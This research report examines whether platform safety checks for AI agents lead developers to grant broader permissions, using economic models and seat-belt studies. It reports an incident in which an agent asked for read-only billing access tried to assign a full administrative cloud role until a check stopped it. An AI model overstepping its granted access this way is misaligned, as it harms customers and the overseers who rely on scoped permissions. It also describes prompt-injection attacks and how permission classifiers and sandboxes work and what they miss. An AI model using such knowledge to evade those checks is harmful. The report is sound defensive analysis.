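# Do shared platform safeguards lead AI developers to give agents broader permissions?

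## What is a centralized safeguard, and what would count as risk compensation?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, sending email, changing files or querying databases, often for many steps without a person directing each one. A developer builds the agent, a deployer runs it inside an organization, and a platform supplies the model or the shared infrastructure. Sometimes one company does all three. Platforms increasingly run safety checks too, using a single filter, sandbox or gateway for every customer. Safety researchers have long asked whether people who get better protection offset some of that protection by taking more risk. The worry with agents is that developers who trust the platform's checks will give their agents more access than the work requires, or stop designing narrow access at all.

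### An agent that reads invoices

Suppose a company wants an agent that answers customers' billing questions. To explain why March cost more than February, the agent has to read one customer's invoices. The developer is in a hurry and connects the agent with an administrator's credentials, because they already exist and never produce a permission error. The same credentials also allow refunds, changes to bank details and the deletion of accounts. The agent would explain the March bill equally well if it could only read that customer's invoices, so customers notice no difference.

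The difference is the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with its permissions. An agent that can only read one customer's invoices can at worst leak them, while one with the administrator's credentials could harm every customer the company has. Misreading an instruction could be enough to cause that harm, and so could prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent reads.

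The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other national cyber agencies, contains a hypothetical case much like this one. An organization gives a customer-support agent broad access at start-up and adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component, exploits permission decisions that the system had stored and never rechecked, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Agents can also create over-broad access themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal incident in which Claude, asked to set up read-only billing access, tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, but an automated check stopped it.

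The standard remedy is least privilege, the design rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the rule to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, and explains that companies gave employees broader permissions based on their roles because nobody could issue new ones for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out which permissions it needs. An agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable or evasive it is. A check that inspects behaviour gives no such guarantee, because it stops only a share of dangerous actions, called its catch rate, and those it misses can do as much damage as the agent's permissions allow.

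*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which a designer can narrow an agent's access. For the billing agent, they would work roughly as follows. The agent can see an invoice-lookup tool but no refund tool. It may call the tool only when the current question requires it, and the call may name only the customer who asked. The result returned to the model leaves out card numbers. Any helper agent gets no more authority than its subtask needs. In this report, permission breadth covers all five levels plus credentials and network access, which makes it hard to measure. A survey that counted only tools would give a tightly restricted billing agent and a loosely restricted one the same score if each had a single database tool.

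### The checks that platforms run

A centralized safeguard is a safety check that the platform builds and runs for all its customers, either replacing or supplementing their own checks. The familiar kind is a classifier, a model that sorts text into acceptable and suspect, applied to the inputs or outputs of the agent's model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the input classifier in its coding agent, Claude Code, scans files, web pages and other tool results for attempted prompt injection and adds a warning before the agent reads anything suspicious. Output classifiers look for harmful content in what the model produces. Neither kind narrows the agent's credentials, so the billing agent could still close the wrong account after reading an innocent customer email, with no suspicious text for either classifier to flag.

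A permission classifier allows or blocks an agent's next action in place of a person answering an approval prompt. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier doesn't review file reads or edits inside the project folder, but it does review shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls but not the agent's commentary, so the agent's arguments can't lead it to a wrong decision. Users still define which domains and services are trusted, and they can edit the rules on what to block. They also still choose the agent's credentials, so a billing agent with administrator rights keeps them even if the classifier blocks it from using them.

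Hosted sandboxes instead isolate the machine on which the agent runs. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Codex coding agents start with network access switched off and can edit files only in the active workspace. Anthropic argues in the same report that a sandbox has to isolate both files and network, because a compromised agent could use access to either one to get around the isolation of the other. The customer still decides which access keys to give the agent inside the sandbox. Even in a flawless sandbox, a billing agent needs a connection to the billing system, and an administrator's key gives it as much access to that system as it would outside the sandbox.

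Gateways sit between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes one, sold by Amazon's cloud division, that blocks every tool call by default and lets through only what the customer's rules permit. It also hides tools that the rules would always forbid. A rule can cap the size of a refund or use a score from a separate filter that looks for prompt attacks. The platform enforces the rules that the customer sets. AWS tests for rules that allow everything, but such a test can't detect that a $500 refund limit is wrong for an agent that should issue no refunds. The gateway also covers only the traffic that customers route through it. In *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS tells developers that the product removes the need for custom security code, which encourages them to hand that work to the gateway. Whether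 this weakens security depends on whether the new rules are as narrow as the code they replace.

Registry scanning checks add-ons for malware. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has a public registry called ClawHub, where people share "skills" that extend what the agent can do. ClawHub sends new skills to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, as The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports. It automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, attaches a warning to suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans everything daily. OpenClaw's maintainers call this "not a silver bullet" and warn that a skill with a well-hidden prompt injection may get through. The person who installs a skill still decides how much access the agent has when the skill runs.

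None of these safeguards determines which permissions are right for a given job. Under the *Singapore Consensus*, agent developers should scope permissions to the current task, deployers should set the points at which an agent must get authorization for anything further, and cloud platforms should provide isolated environments. No one further down is assigned the first two tasks if developers and deployers stop doing them.

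### Who supplies the guardrails

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents, using public material up to 31 December 2025. Consumer agents typically come with guardrails built in. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for instance, runs in a hosted virtual computer with limited network access. Platforms for building agents, such as Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offer guardrails as optional modules and leave the rest to the customer. Seven of the 13 enterprise products have documented options for setting up guardrails but no documented sandboxing or containment. Across all 30 agents, eight limit the permissions and actions of their tools, seven have defences against prompt injection, nine have some documented form of isolation, and nine have no documented guardrails.

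HubSpot, for example, shares responsibility for safety with the businesses that use Breeze to assemble agents from templates. Actions need human approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when a record changes can run without approval. Tool permissions and user roles impose most of the limits on what an agent can do. Because HubSpot cannot foresee every use and its customers cannot inspect the model, neither fully knows what the other has contributed to the agent's safety.

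These counts cover only what companies documented. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests, and only four of the 30 developers' entries drew substantive comments, so some guardrails surely exist undocumented. The data are also a year old, and in August 2026 Anthropic made its permission classifier the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. Still, the split suggests where to look for risk compensation, which requires both a shared safeguard and a customer who controls access. Users of a consumer agent mostly take the permissions that come with the product and can loosen little beyond choosing which accounts to connect. A company on a builder platform sets permissions itself but may have no built-in safeguard. Both conditions are most clearly present in coding agents and gateways.

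### Risk compensation and its neighbours

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard has made an activity safer or made it seem so. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a protective behaviour, which makes some bad event less likely, inducing a risky behaviour, which makes that event more likely. In the running example, the platform introduces a permission classifier, and a developer who would otherwise have requested a read-only key uses the administrator's key, expecting the classifier to catch anything serious.

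Several mechanisms other than risk compensation can lead a developer to give an agent the same administrator's key. One is crowding out, in which a developer does less safety work because someone else now does some. For example, the developer might delete a check that an invoice belongs to the customer who asked for it, because the gateway has a similar check. This need not widen the agent's access, and customers benefit if the gateway's check is better than the deleted one. Crowding out becomes risk compensation when the developer stops doing the work that kept permissions narrow.

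Moral hazard occurs when a developer takes less care because someone else bears part of the loss, such as an insurer, the platform or the customers whose invoices leak. The developer need not believe the agent has become safer, and a change in liability could fix the problem without changing the safeguard.

Risk homeostasis is a much stronger theory than risk compensation. It holds that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. Aranguren and colleagues complain that debates about masks tend to conflate the two. Risk compensation is an observable pattern in which people change their behaviour after a safeguard is introduced, and the change pushes the objective risk back up. Homeostasis is one psychological explanation for that pattern. A developer who loosens permissions slightly after getting a classifier has compensated, but this doesn't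 show that the developer was trying to return to a preferred level of risk.

Access can also widen through habituation, the fading of attention with repetition. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts, though no new protection had been added in between. A developer worn down by prompts may well grant blanket permission just to stop them, and an outside observer would see access widen even though no safeguard was involved.

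### What a demonstration would need

To show risk compensation in agent permissions, a study has to establish that developers broadened permissions or took fewer precautions, that the safeguard caused the change, and how large the change was relative to the safeguard's benefit. The mask experiments established the equivalent of all three.

In Paris in 2021, Aranguren and colleagues had testers, sometimes masked and sometimes not, ask pedestrians for directions from one metre away while a colleague recorded how close the pedestrian came. Over more than 4,500 encounters, pedestrians came between 1 and 4 centimetres closer on average when the tester was masked. The experimenters controlled who met a masked tester, so the difference can be attributed to the mask. In a virtual-reality experiment with 64 participants, people stood 12% to 18% closer to masked characters, but the effect disappeared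 among those whose estimate of the infection risk had not changed. The team then modelled contagion using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, with a mask that only halves the risk and people who come 15 centimetres closer because of it. In the model, the mask still reduced the risk by more than the lost distance increased it, though the team concedes that the shape of the model's curve is partly assumed. The street experiment is relevant to shared safeguards because the tester wore the mask, so pedestrians were responding to protection that someone else supplied.

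The offset ratio measures the size of the effect as the share of a safeguard's expected benefit that changed behaviour cancels. Suppose the billing agent would cause expected losses of $100,000 a year without a platform's classifier, and $20,000 with it if the developer left permissions unchanged. The classifier's expected benefit is then $80,000. If the developer broadens permissions and expected losses rise to $40,000, the change cancels $20,000 of that benefit, and the offset ratio is 0.25. A ratio of 1 means the safeguard has no net benefit, which is roughly what the economist Sam Peltzman concluded about American car-safety rules in 1975. If the ratio is above 1, expected losses are higher than they would be without the safeguard.

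Risk compensation is harder to measure with AI agents than in traffic. If a developer deletes custom code and writes an equally strict gateway rule, a study that looked only at the code would wrongly record a decline in precautions. Establishing cause is even harder, because excess access is long-standing and common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, automated jobs on the code-hosting site, had more privileges than they needed. Developers also have a separate reason to give agents a broad set of tools, since much of an agent's value lies in its flexibility. Broad permissions behind a shared safeguard are therefore weak evidence that the safeguard caused them. A study would have to compare similar developers with and without the safeguard, or the same developers before and after, and rule out other explanations,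 such as a better model arriving in the same month. To calculate an offset ratio, it would also need the safeguard's catch rate and an estimate of the losses when the safeguard misses something.

Even complete proof of risk compensation would not show that anyone had made a mistake, because part of the point of safety is to let people do more. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend widening an agent's access and autonomy in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. However, they also tell organizations never to grant broad or unrestricted access and to keep agents to low-risk tasks. Anthropic advertises longer autonomous runs as a benefit of auto mode and reports that business customers who adopted it ship about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose to adopt it, so the figure may overstate its effect, but a developer could sensibly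 accept an offset ratio of 0.25 for a gain of about that size.

The purpose of the extra access matters. If the billing agent is allowed to issue small refunds, with a gateway rule capping them, customers get something they want. If it is given an administrator's credentials to read invoices, it still does only what it could do before. This saves the developer an afternoon's work, while customers bear most of the added risk.

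## When would a shared safeguard make developers less careful?

A safeguard that stops most dangerous actions leaves room for a good deal of carelessness before anyone ends up worse off. How much room depends on its catch rate. Write H0 for the expected harm before the safeguard, H1 for the harm with the safeguard if developers change nothing, and H2 for the harm that actually follows. The offset ratio can then be written as a formula:

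offset ratio = (H2 − H1) / (H0 − H1)

Suppose agents would cause 100 units of harm a year, and a permission classifier with an illustrative 90% catch rate cuts this to 10. If developers respond by doubling exposure, the amount of potential harm that reaches the classifier, harm rises to 20. Their agents might take twice as many risky actions, or each mistake might do twice the damage. The extra 10 units cancel 11% of the original 90-unit reduction, so the offset ratio is 11%. Exposure would have to grow tenfold to cancel the whole benefit. In general, the break-even multiple is 1/(1 − catch rate), which is 2 for a check that catches half of dangerous actions and 100 for one that catches 99%.

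A developer can widen an agent's access far more than tenfold with one line of configuration, whereas a driver can't go ten times faster because the car has better brakes. If the billing agent could read one customer's invoices and can now read 10,000 customers' invoices, a failure could affect 10,000 times as many customers. Expected harm grows by less, since most failures don't exploit every permission, but a tenfold increase seems plausible.

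The break-even formula also assumes that the catch rate stays constant. Wider access brings new kinds of action, which the classifier may be worse at judging. If the catch rate falls to 80% while exposure doubles, harm reaches 40 and the offset ratio is a third. The same arithmetic applies to crowding out. If a developer removes their own check, which had stopped half of all dangerous actions, twice as many reach the platform's classifier, provided the two checks tend to miss different things.

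Traffic researchers have long used an equivalent measure. In Leonard Evans's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), the actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the change engineers expected, so f is the offset ratio with its sign reversed. Evans called f "human behavior feedback" and disliked the term "risk compensation" because it assumes an explanation that the data may not support. The neutral name also covers a negative offset, where people become more careful. For example, fastening a seat belt might remind a driver that crashes happen, and a developer who sees the classifier stop an agent from deleting a database might give the agent a key with narrower permissions.

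### A developer who can always use more access

Predicting how far exposure will grow requires a model of what the developer wants. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a very simple one. Its running example is an AI company that risks an existential catastrophe, but Trammell notes that the same mathematics could describe anyone deploying anything that might go badly wrong. Here it describes a company deploying an agent.

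Let C be the agent's exposure, measured by what it is worth to the company, so that one more unit of C is one more unit of value. Let S be the amount of safety work that other people have done, such as the platform's classifier. A serious failure leaves the company with a value of zero. If no failure occurs, the company has C + k, where k is what it would have had without any agent. The chance of avoiding failure, which Trammell calls survival, is e^(−C/S). It falls as exposure grows and rises with safety work. The company's expected value is therefore:

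(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

The company chooses C and takes S as given. A small increase in C has two effects. It adds value at the rate e^(−C/S), because the company enjoys the extra unit only if nothing fails. It also makes failure more likely, which costs the company value at the rate (C + k) × e^(−C/S) / S. The company keeps widening access until the two rates are equal, at which point (C + k)/S = 1, or:

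C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, the company deploys nothing and C is 0. Otherwise, C = S − k, and the survival formula becomes e^(−1 + k/S). When k is positive, this value falls as S rises, so more safety work leads to more failures.

With k = 1 and S = 2, the company chooses C = 1 and survives with probability 0.61. If the platform doubles S to 4, the company chooses C = 3 and its probability of survival falls to 0.47. If it had kept C at 1, that probability would have risen to 0.78. With harm measured as the probability of failure, the offset ratio is about 1.8. Nobody has made a mistake, because the company accepts the extra failures in exchange for an expected value that rises from 1.21 to 1.89.

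This happens because Trammell's safety work reduces how much each unit of exposure lowers the chance of survival. One more unit raises the value at stake by a fraction 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a fraction 1/S, and the company expands until the two fractions are equal. Doubling S halves the second fraction, so the company expands until C + k has doubled. Since k is fixed, C more than doubles, and in the example it triples. If k is zero, C exactly doubles, survival stays at 0.37 whatever the platform does, and the offset ratio is 1. Even a complete offset in real data would not confirm risk homeostasis, since this model can produce one without anyone having a preferred level of risk.

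Other economic models predict a milder response. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes one by Dulisse in which a safety device gives drivers extra safety and they trade part of it for speed, ending up both safer and faster than before. The two models disagree because Dulisse's assumes the device benefits every driver equally, whereas the other assumes the benefit grows with the risk a driver takes. A permission classifier seems closer to the second case. It removes a share of the harm an agent could do, so it helps more with an agent that has an administrator's key than with one that can read a single invoice.

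### When there is little left to gain

Trammell's result depends heavily on the assumption that more exposure is always worth having. Suppose the company has no use for exposure beyond C = 3. It behaves as before until S reaches 4. After that, it gains nothing by widening access further, so additional safety work only increases the chance of survival. The table shows both cases for k = 1.

| Safety work S | Exposure chosen, no ceiling | Survival | Exposure chosen, ceiling of 3 | Survival |
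|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.86 |

A classifier with a 90% catch rate multiplies S by ten, because each unit of exposure becomes a tenth as dangerous. A company that starts at S = 2 moves to S = 20. Without a ceiling, its exposure rises to 19 times the original level, well above the break-even multiple of 10, and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.39. With the ceiling, exposure only triples and survival rises to 0.86. A weak classifier can still reduce survival under a ceiling. In this example, it must catch more than two-thirds of dangerous actions to make the company safer.

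Trammell uses aviation to illustrate the same U-shape. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements made flying worthwhile, which exposed more people to crashes. Later improvements mostly saved lives, because there is little to gain from flying an airliner recklessly. Trammell doubts that the response stops as abruptly as it does in the table, and expects people to take a little extra risk even with very safe systems.

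The billing agent has a low ceiling because it needs only the invoices of the customer who is asking. An office assistant that reads mail, books travel and pays suppliers has a much higher ceiling because nearly every new connection makes it more useful. Better models probably raise both ceilings, since a more capable agent can use more access.

One commenter on Trammell's essay objected that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that a safeguard can free people to do more only if fear was holding them back. Trammell largely agreed, and guessed in 2024 that AI companies were not holding back much, though this could well change. The objection has some force for agents. A developer who grants administrator access with or without a classifier cannot broaden the agent's permissions any further, so the classifier's benefit is not offset. If excess access is as common among agents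 as it is among GitHub workflows, many developers may be in this position. Their agents would already have too much access, but the offset ratio would be better because a classifier would not lead them to grant more.

The perverse result can occur even if the company doesn't overestimate the safeguard, but overestimating it makes matters worse. If the company believes S is twice its true value, it chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and S = 2, it then takes on 3 units of exposure instead of 1, and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.22. A worthless check that everyone believes in could do this much harm even under the ceiling. Once a company is at its ceiling, more overconfidence changes nothing because the company has no more access to grant.

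The value of k depends on who bears the loss from a breach. An established company could lose its existing business, so its k is large. A start-up with nothing but its agent has a k near zero. If customers bear most of the loss, the company may be better off deploying the agent and suffering a breach than never deploying it, in which case k is negative. With k = −1 and S = 2, the company chooses C = 3 and survives with probability 0.22. Doubling S raises this to 0.29. Developers with the least to lose therefore take the most risk at every level of protection, but a better safeguard reliably makes them safer. More than complete compensation occurs among careful developers, who relax when the safeguard improves.

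The model makes the safeguard look better than it should by treating every failure as equally bad. An agent with broad permissions can cause worse failures as well as more of them. If the loss from each failure grows in proportion to C, the move from S = 2 to S = 4 raises expected harm about fourfold instead of by a third. A developer who had to pay for those larger losses would limit permissions more than the model predicts, but a developer whose customers paid for them would not.

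Trammell guesses that compensation is usually only partial, in part because people take time to react and everyone is safer in the meantime. This delay may be shorter for AI developers than for drivers. Drivers may need years to notice that cars have improved, but a developer can read a product announcement and swap in a key with broader permissions the same afternoon.

### When one check can replace another

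Trammell leaves out the developer's own safety work to isolate risk compensation. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* covers the other effect, crowding out. Each party chooses how much effort to put into a system's reliability, pays for that effort, and benefits if the system works. The system's reliability depends on how the efforts combine, which Varian illustrates with the walls of a city. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters. In the weakest-link case, there is one wall, and attackers come over its lowest point. The total-effort case lies between these two, and the wall's strength depends on the sum of everyone's work.

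As an example with invented numbers, suppose that effort x makes the system work with probability 1 − e^(−x). A party acting alone stops when more effort would cost more than it brings in. The system's reliability is then 1 − c/v, where c is the cost of a unit of effort and v is what a working system is worth to that party. If v/c is 5 for a developer and 10 for the platform, the developer would stop at 80% reliability and the platform at 90%.

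When efforts add up, only the platform makes any effort. It supplies the 90% reliability it wants, and the developer, who would have been content with 80%, does nothing. If the developer had kept up its old effort, reliability would have been 98%. The failure rate therefore falls from 20% to 10% instead of to 2%, an offset ratio of 44%. In the best-shot case, the developer also stops, but this is sensible because the weaker safeguard was redundant and no protection is lost.

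In the weakest-link case, the system is only as reliable as the less motivated party makes it, which here means 80% at best. The developer has no reason to reduce effort when the platform improves, because any reduction would immediately lower the system's reliability. The platform also has no reason to go beyond 80%.

Two prompt-injection filters reading the same web page are close to the best-shot or total-effort case. A locked-down sandbox with an administrator's key inside it is closer to the weakest-link case, because an attacker who gets the key does not need to break the sandbox. Varian assumes that everyone knows which case they are in. It is more worrying when a developer mistakes a weakest-link system for a best-shot one and stops limiting the key's permissions because the sandbox is excellent.

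Free riding also leaves the shared check weaker than it should be, because the platform weighs only its own losses against the cost of the check. If the platform has a stake of 10 and each of 100 developers has a stake of 5, the combined stake of 510 would justify 99.8% reliability, but the platform still stops at 90%. Real platforms charge for their services, which gives them some reason to care about customers' losses, and Varian shows that a suitable fine could provide the rest of the incentive.

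This can get worse if the platform moves first and developers can see what it has done, because it might then leave the work to them. In the example, leaving it to them would earn the platform 8, against 6.7 from building the check itself, and would lower reliability to 80%. With a stake of 40 instead of 10, the platform would build the check. Many builder platforms in the 2025 AI Agent Index offer guardrails as optional modules. They could be making this calculation, but their customers' needs could equally differ too much for one default.

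Varian adds an attacker near the end of the paper. The attacker gives up if the cost of attacking, as a share of the prize, is higher than the cost of defending, as a share of what the defender protects. If it is lower, the defender has to defend as hard as it can. Broad permissions increase the prize, but they increase the developer's stake to match only if the developer bears the loss. When customers bear it, wider access can turn an agent that nobody bothers to attack into one under constant attack.

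### A maker and a specialist

Varian's developer puts in less effort because extra reliability is worth less once the system is already fairly reliable. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) instead assumes that revenue rises in direct proportion to the product's final level of safety, so this kind of crowding out disappears. In its model, a maker of general-purpose AI first brings the technology to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can raise that level further. They split the revenue, and each pays a cost equal to the square of its own contribution.

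With the constants set to 1 and revenue split equally, the specialist gains half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds. It stops adding safety when the next unit would cost that much, which happens at 0.25 however safe the maker's technology already was. The maker also contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator forces the maker up to 0.5, the specialist still adds 0.25 and the total rises to 0.75, so the offset ratio for a better shared safeguard is zero.

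In this model, the upstream firm, the maker, becomes less careful. Suppose a regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a final safety level of 0.49, slightly below what the two firms would have reached without regulation. The maker can now contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist has to make up the difference. Safety falls to 0.49, the maker's payoff rises from 0.19 to about 0.25, and the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some weak requirement of this kind backfires. If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the maker and a final level of 1 from the specialist, safety reaches 1 and both payoffs rise to 0.25. The firms can't reach this outcome through promises alone, because once the maker has contributed 0.5, the specialist earns more by adding 0.25 than by adding 0.5.

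For agents, this suggests the opposite worry, that platforms will do less if weak rules require their customers to run checks. The result is also less reassuring about customers than the zero offset implies. The specialist keeps contributing because buyers pay for safety, but buyers can rarely see how broad an agent's permissions are. If narrow access earns no revenue, the specialist puts no effort into it before or after the safeguard arrives, so a low offset ratio would only reflect how little care the specialist took to begin with. The payoffs also exclude harm to outsiders, such as the people whose invoices leak, so a rule can make both firms better off and still leave those people badly protected.

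### Noticing the safeguard and being free to react

In all three models, people know about one another's safety work and can respond as they like. Developers often don't know about others' safety work or can't respond freely to it. In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund proposed four conditions for judging when people will compensate for added safety. Vrolix lists them as visibility, effect, motivation and control. By these rules of thumb, people won't compensate for a measure if they don't notice it, aren't affected by it, have no motive to change their behavior, or aren't free to change it.

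Some agent safeguards are much more visible to developers than others. A classifier that silently scans tool results for injected instructions is like the side-guard beams in car doors, which Evans cites as a measure that most road users don't know about and so barely react to. Claude Code's auto mode is highly visible, because developers see it working each time the agent proceeds without asking. Marketing can also make developers aware of a hidden safeguard, as AWS's does for its gateway.

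Effect means that the safeguard changes the work itself or how safe people feel doing it. Removing approval prompts does both. Vrolix also reports a proposal by several traffic researchers that people adapt more to measures that prevent accidents than to those that make accidents less severe, because only the former give immediate feedback. By analogy, developers should adapt more to a classifier that visibly blocks bad commands than to backups, which limit the damage from a deletion but go unnoticed until something has gone wrong.

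Developers almost always have a motive to grant broader permissions, because broad credentials save so much trouble. The motive is weaker when an agent already does one narrow job well with a narrow credential, since replacing that credential would take work. Even then, the developer may respond to the safeguard on the next project by never creating a narrow credential. A study that followed only existing agents would miss this.

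Developers differ most from drivers in how tightly their behavior can be controlled. Police can't watch every road, but a company can make it impossible for developers to issue their own credentials. If a security team grants each agent's access and reviews every request, even a developer who trusts the classifier completely can't broaden an agent's permissions alone. But the security team's members also read the platform's announcements, and if they start approving broader requests because a classifier is in place, they are compensating for the safeguard instead of the developers.

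Hedlund's conditions are rules of thumb from injury prevention and give no numbers, but they suggest that compensation is most likely when a developer works alone on a coding agent, uses personal credentials, and has just switched on a classifier that replaces the prompts. It should be least likely among users of a consumer agent whose maker fixes the permissions and runs its filters where users can't see them.

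## What does traffic safety show?

Governments count road deaths, which gives traffic researchers an advantage over anyone studying AI agents. For about fifty years, economists and engineers have used those counts, along with taxi fleets, test tracks and driving simulators, to find out how much drivers offset the benefit of a safety measure by driving less carefully. The amount depends heavily on the measure. Drivers seem to offset little of the benefit of seat belts and more of the benefit of better brakes, and they pay less attention when the car does part of the driving.

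### Peltzman's claim

In the mid-1960s the United States began requiring safety equipment in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and dual braking systems. Peltzman concluded in 1975 that these rules had not reduced the highway death rate at all. In his theory, drivers accept some risk in exchange for "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. A safer car makes intense driving less risky, so they drive more intensely. The theory doesn't predict how much more, so the claim that drivers had offset the whole benefit depended on the data.

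Peltzman used American accident data from 1947 to 1972. According to Vrolix, he used the death rate's earlier relationship with alcohol, youth, speed, income, the cost of accidents and a time trend to project what the rate would have been without regulation. Regulation appeared to have made no difference to the overall death rate. Peltzman also found that deaths had shifted from drivers towards pedestrians and that accidents with only property damage had increased, which is consistent with well-protected drivers taking more chances.

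The projection is the weak point, because any factor missing from the model that made American roads more dangerous after the mid-1960s would hide a real benefit of the rules. In 1984 Crandall and Graham repeated the analysis with data up to 1981 and added several missing factors, such as the shares of driving on rural roads and by trucks, and the average weight of cars. They still found some sign of compensation in the deaths of pedestrians and cyclists, but much less than needed to offset the lives saved inside cars.

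Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, objected to the idea that drivers weigh risk against time. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, he finds it hard to imagine a drunk driver speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45. He also mentions a survey in Kuwait one August in which 30% of car occupants had no destination and were driving around to keep cool. These examples are a better objection to models in which drivers care only about time than to Peltzman's, which also counts thrills. Evans has stronger evidence against the idea that drivers always return to the same level of risk. American traffic deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988.

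### Seat belts and the people outside the car

Seat belts don't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so if more of them die after a belt law takes effect, and nothing else has changed, drivers must have become more dangerous. Most studies of belt laws have therefore looked for compensation by examining deaths outside the car.

Some studies of seat belt laws found that deaths rose among people outside cars. Britain's law took effect at the end of January 1983, and Harvey and Durbin compared monthly figures from before and after. Casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin were cautious about the rise because they had studied only one law in one country, and something else could have caused it.

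The United States offered a better test because its states adopted seat belt laws at different times. New York's law came first, in December 1984, and every state except New Hampshire had followed by 1997. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared each state before and after its law, and with other states in the same year. This keeps lasting differences between states, such as weather, and national changes, such as safer cars, from being mistaken for effects of the laws.

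Cohen and Einav also had figures on how many people in each state actually wore belts. People are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, so a simple comparison across states can look like evidence of risk compensation. It showed more deaths, both inside and outside cars, where more people wore belts. Cohen and Einav then compared each state with itself over time and counted only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. In this comparison, more belt use meant fewer deaths inside cars, and its effect on deaths among everyone else was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They think some earlier reports of risk compensation came from failing to account for how dangerous the roads already were.

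Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) reproduced these results in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* and extended the data to 2019. They distinguished primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, from secondary laws, which require another reason for the stop. Primary laws reduced the death rate inside cars by 5% to 9%. Secondary laws had a smaller effect that depended on the statistical method. The standard method can give wrong estimates when a law's effect changes over time or differs between states, so they also used a newer method designed for such cases. It confirmed the result for primary laws. None of their main estimates showed a significant rise in deaths outside cars.

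The timing is also hard to reconcile with drivers taking more risks as they get used to feeling safe. In one set of estimates, deaths inside cars were about 5% lower in the year a primary law took effect and almost 9% lower after four years or more. If drivers had gradually offset the benefit, the reduction should have shrunk.

A few versions of the analysis pointed to compensation. When Cohen and Einav measured percentage changes in death rates instead of absolute changes, primary laws were associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars. They left this unexplained but doubted that belts were the cause, since the rise disappeared when they used absolute changes and their results for belt use showed no similar pattern. Anderson and colleagues found a similar rise in the original years, but it was no longer statistically significant once they added the later years. When they gave populous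 states more weight, deaths outside cars rose in three of four versions for states that upgraded from a secondary to a primary law.

These exceptions matter because the pedestrian test is not very precise. In Cohen and Einav's data, only about 5,000 people a year died outside cars, compared with 35,000 inside. Most of the main estimates by Anderson and colleagues are compatible with primary laws raising deaths outside cars by between 6% and 13%, though each best guess is a slight fall.

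A rise of that size would mean a lot of compensation, because more dangerous driving also kills people inside cars. The same version of the analysis found a 6% fall in deaths inside cars. If the 9% figure is right and all driving became 9% more dangerous, those deaths would have fallen by about 14% had drivers not changed. Applied to the whole country, these rates would reduce total deaths from 40,000 to about 38,350, rather than to about 35,200 without the change in driving, so the offset ratio would be about two-thirds. Even on this pessimistic reading, which is probably wrong, the laws save lives, but the pedestrian figures alone can't rule out a substantial offset.

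Deaths also fell by less than engineers would expect. Laboratory work suggests that belts prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in crashes. About 31% of people wore belts before the laws, and primary laws raised this by 22 percentage points. If the new wearers had been typical drivers, deaths should have fallen by roughly 10% to 13%, but Anderson and colleagues found a fall of 5% to 9%.

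One reason for this shortfall is that cautious people are the most likely to obey a belt law, so the drivers most likely to crash are the last to buckle up. Evans concluded that the observed savings roughly match the expected ones after allowing for this. He judged, without presenting it as a calculation, that drivers cancel at most a tenth of a belt's benefit by driving less carefully, and may even become slightly more careful.

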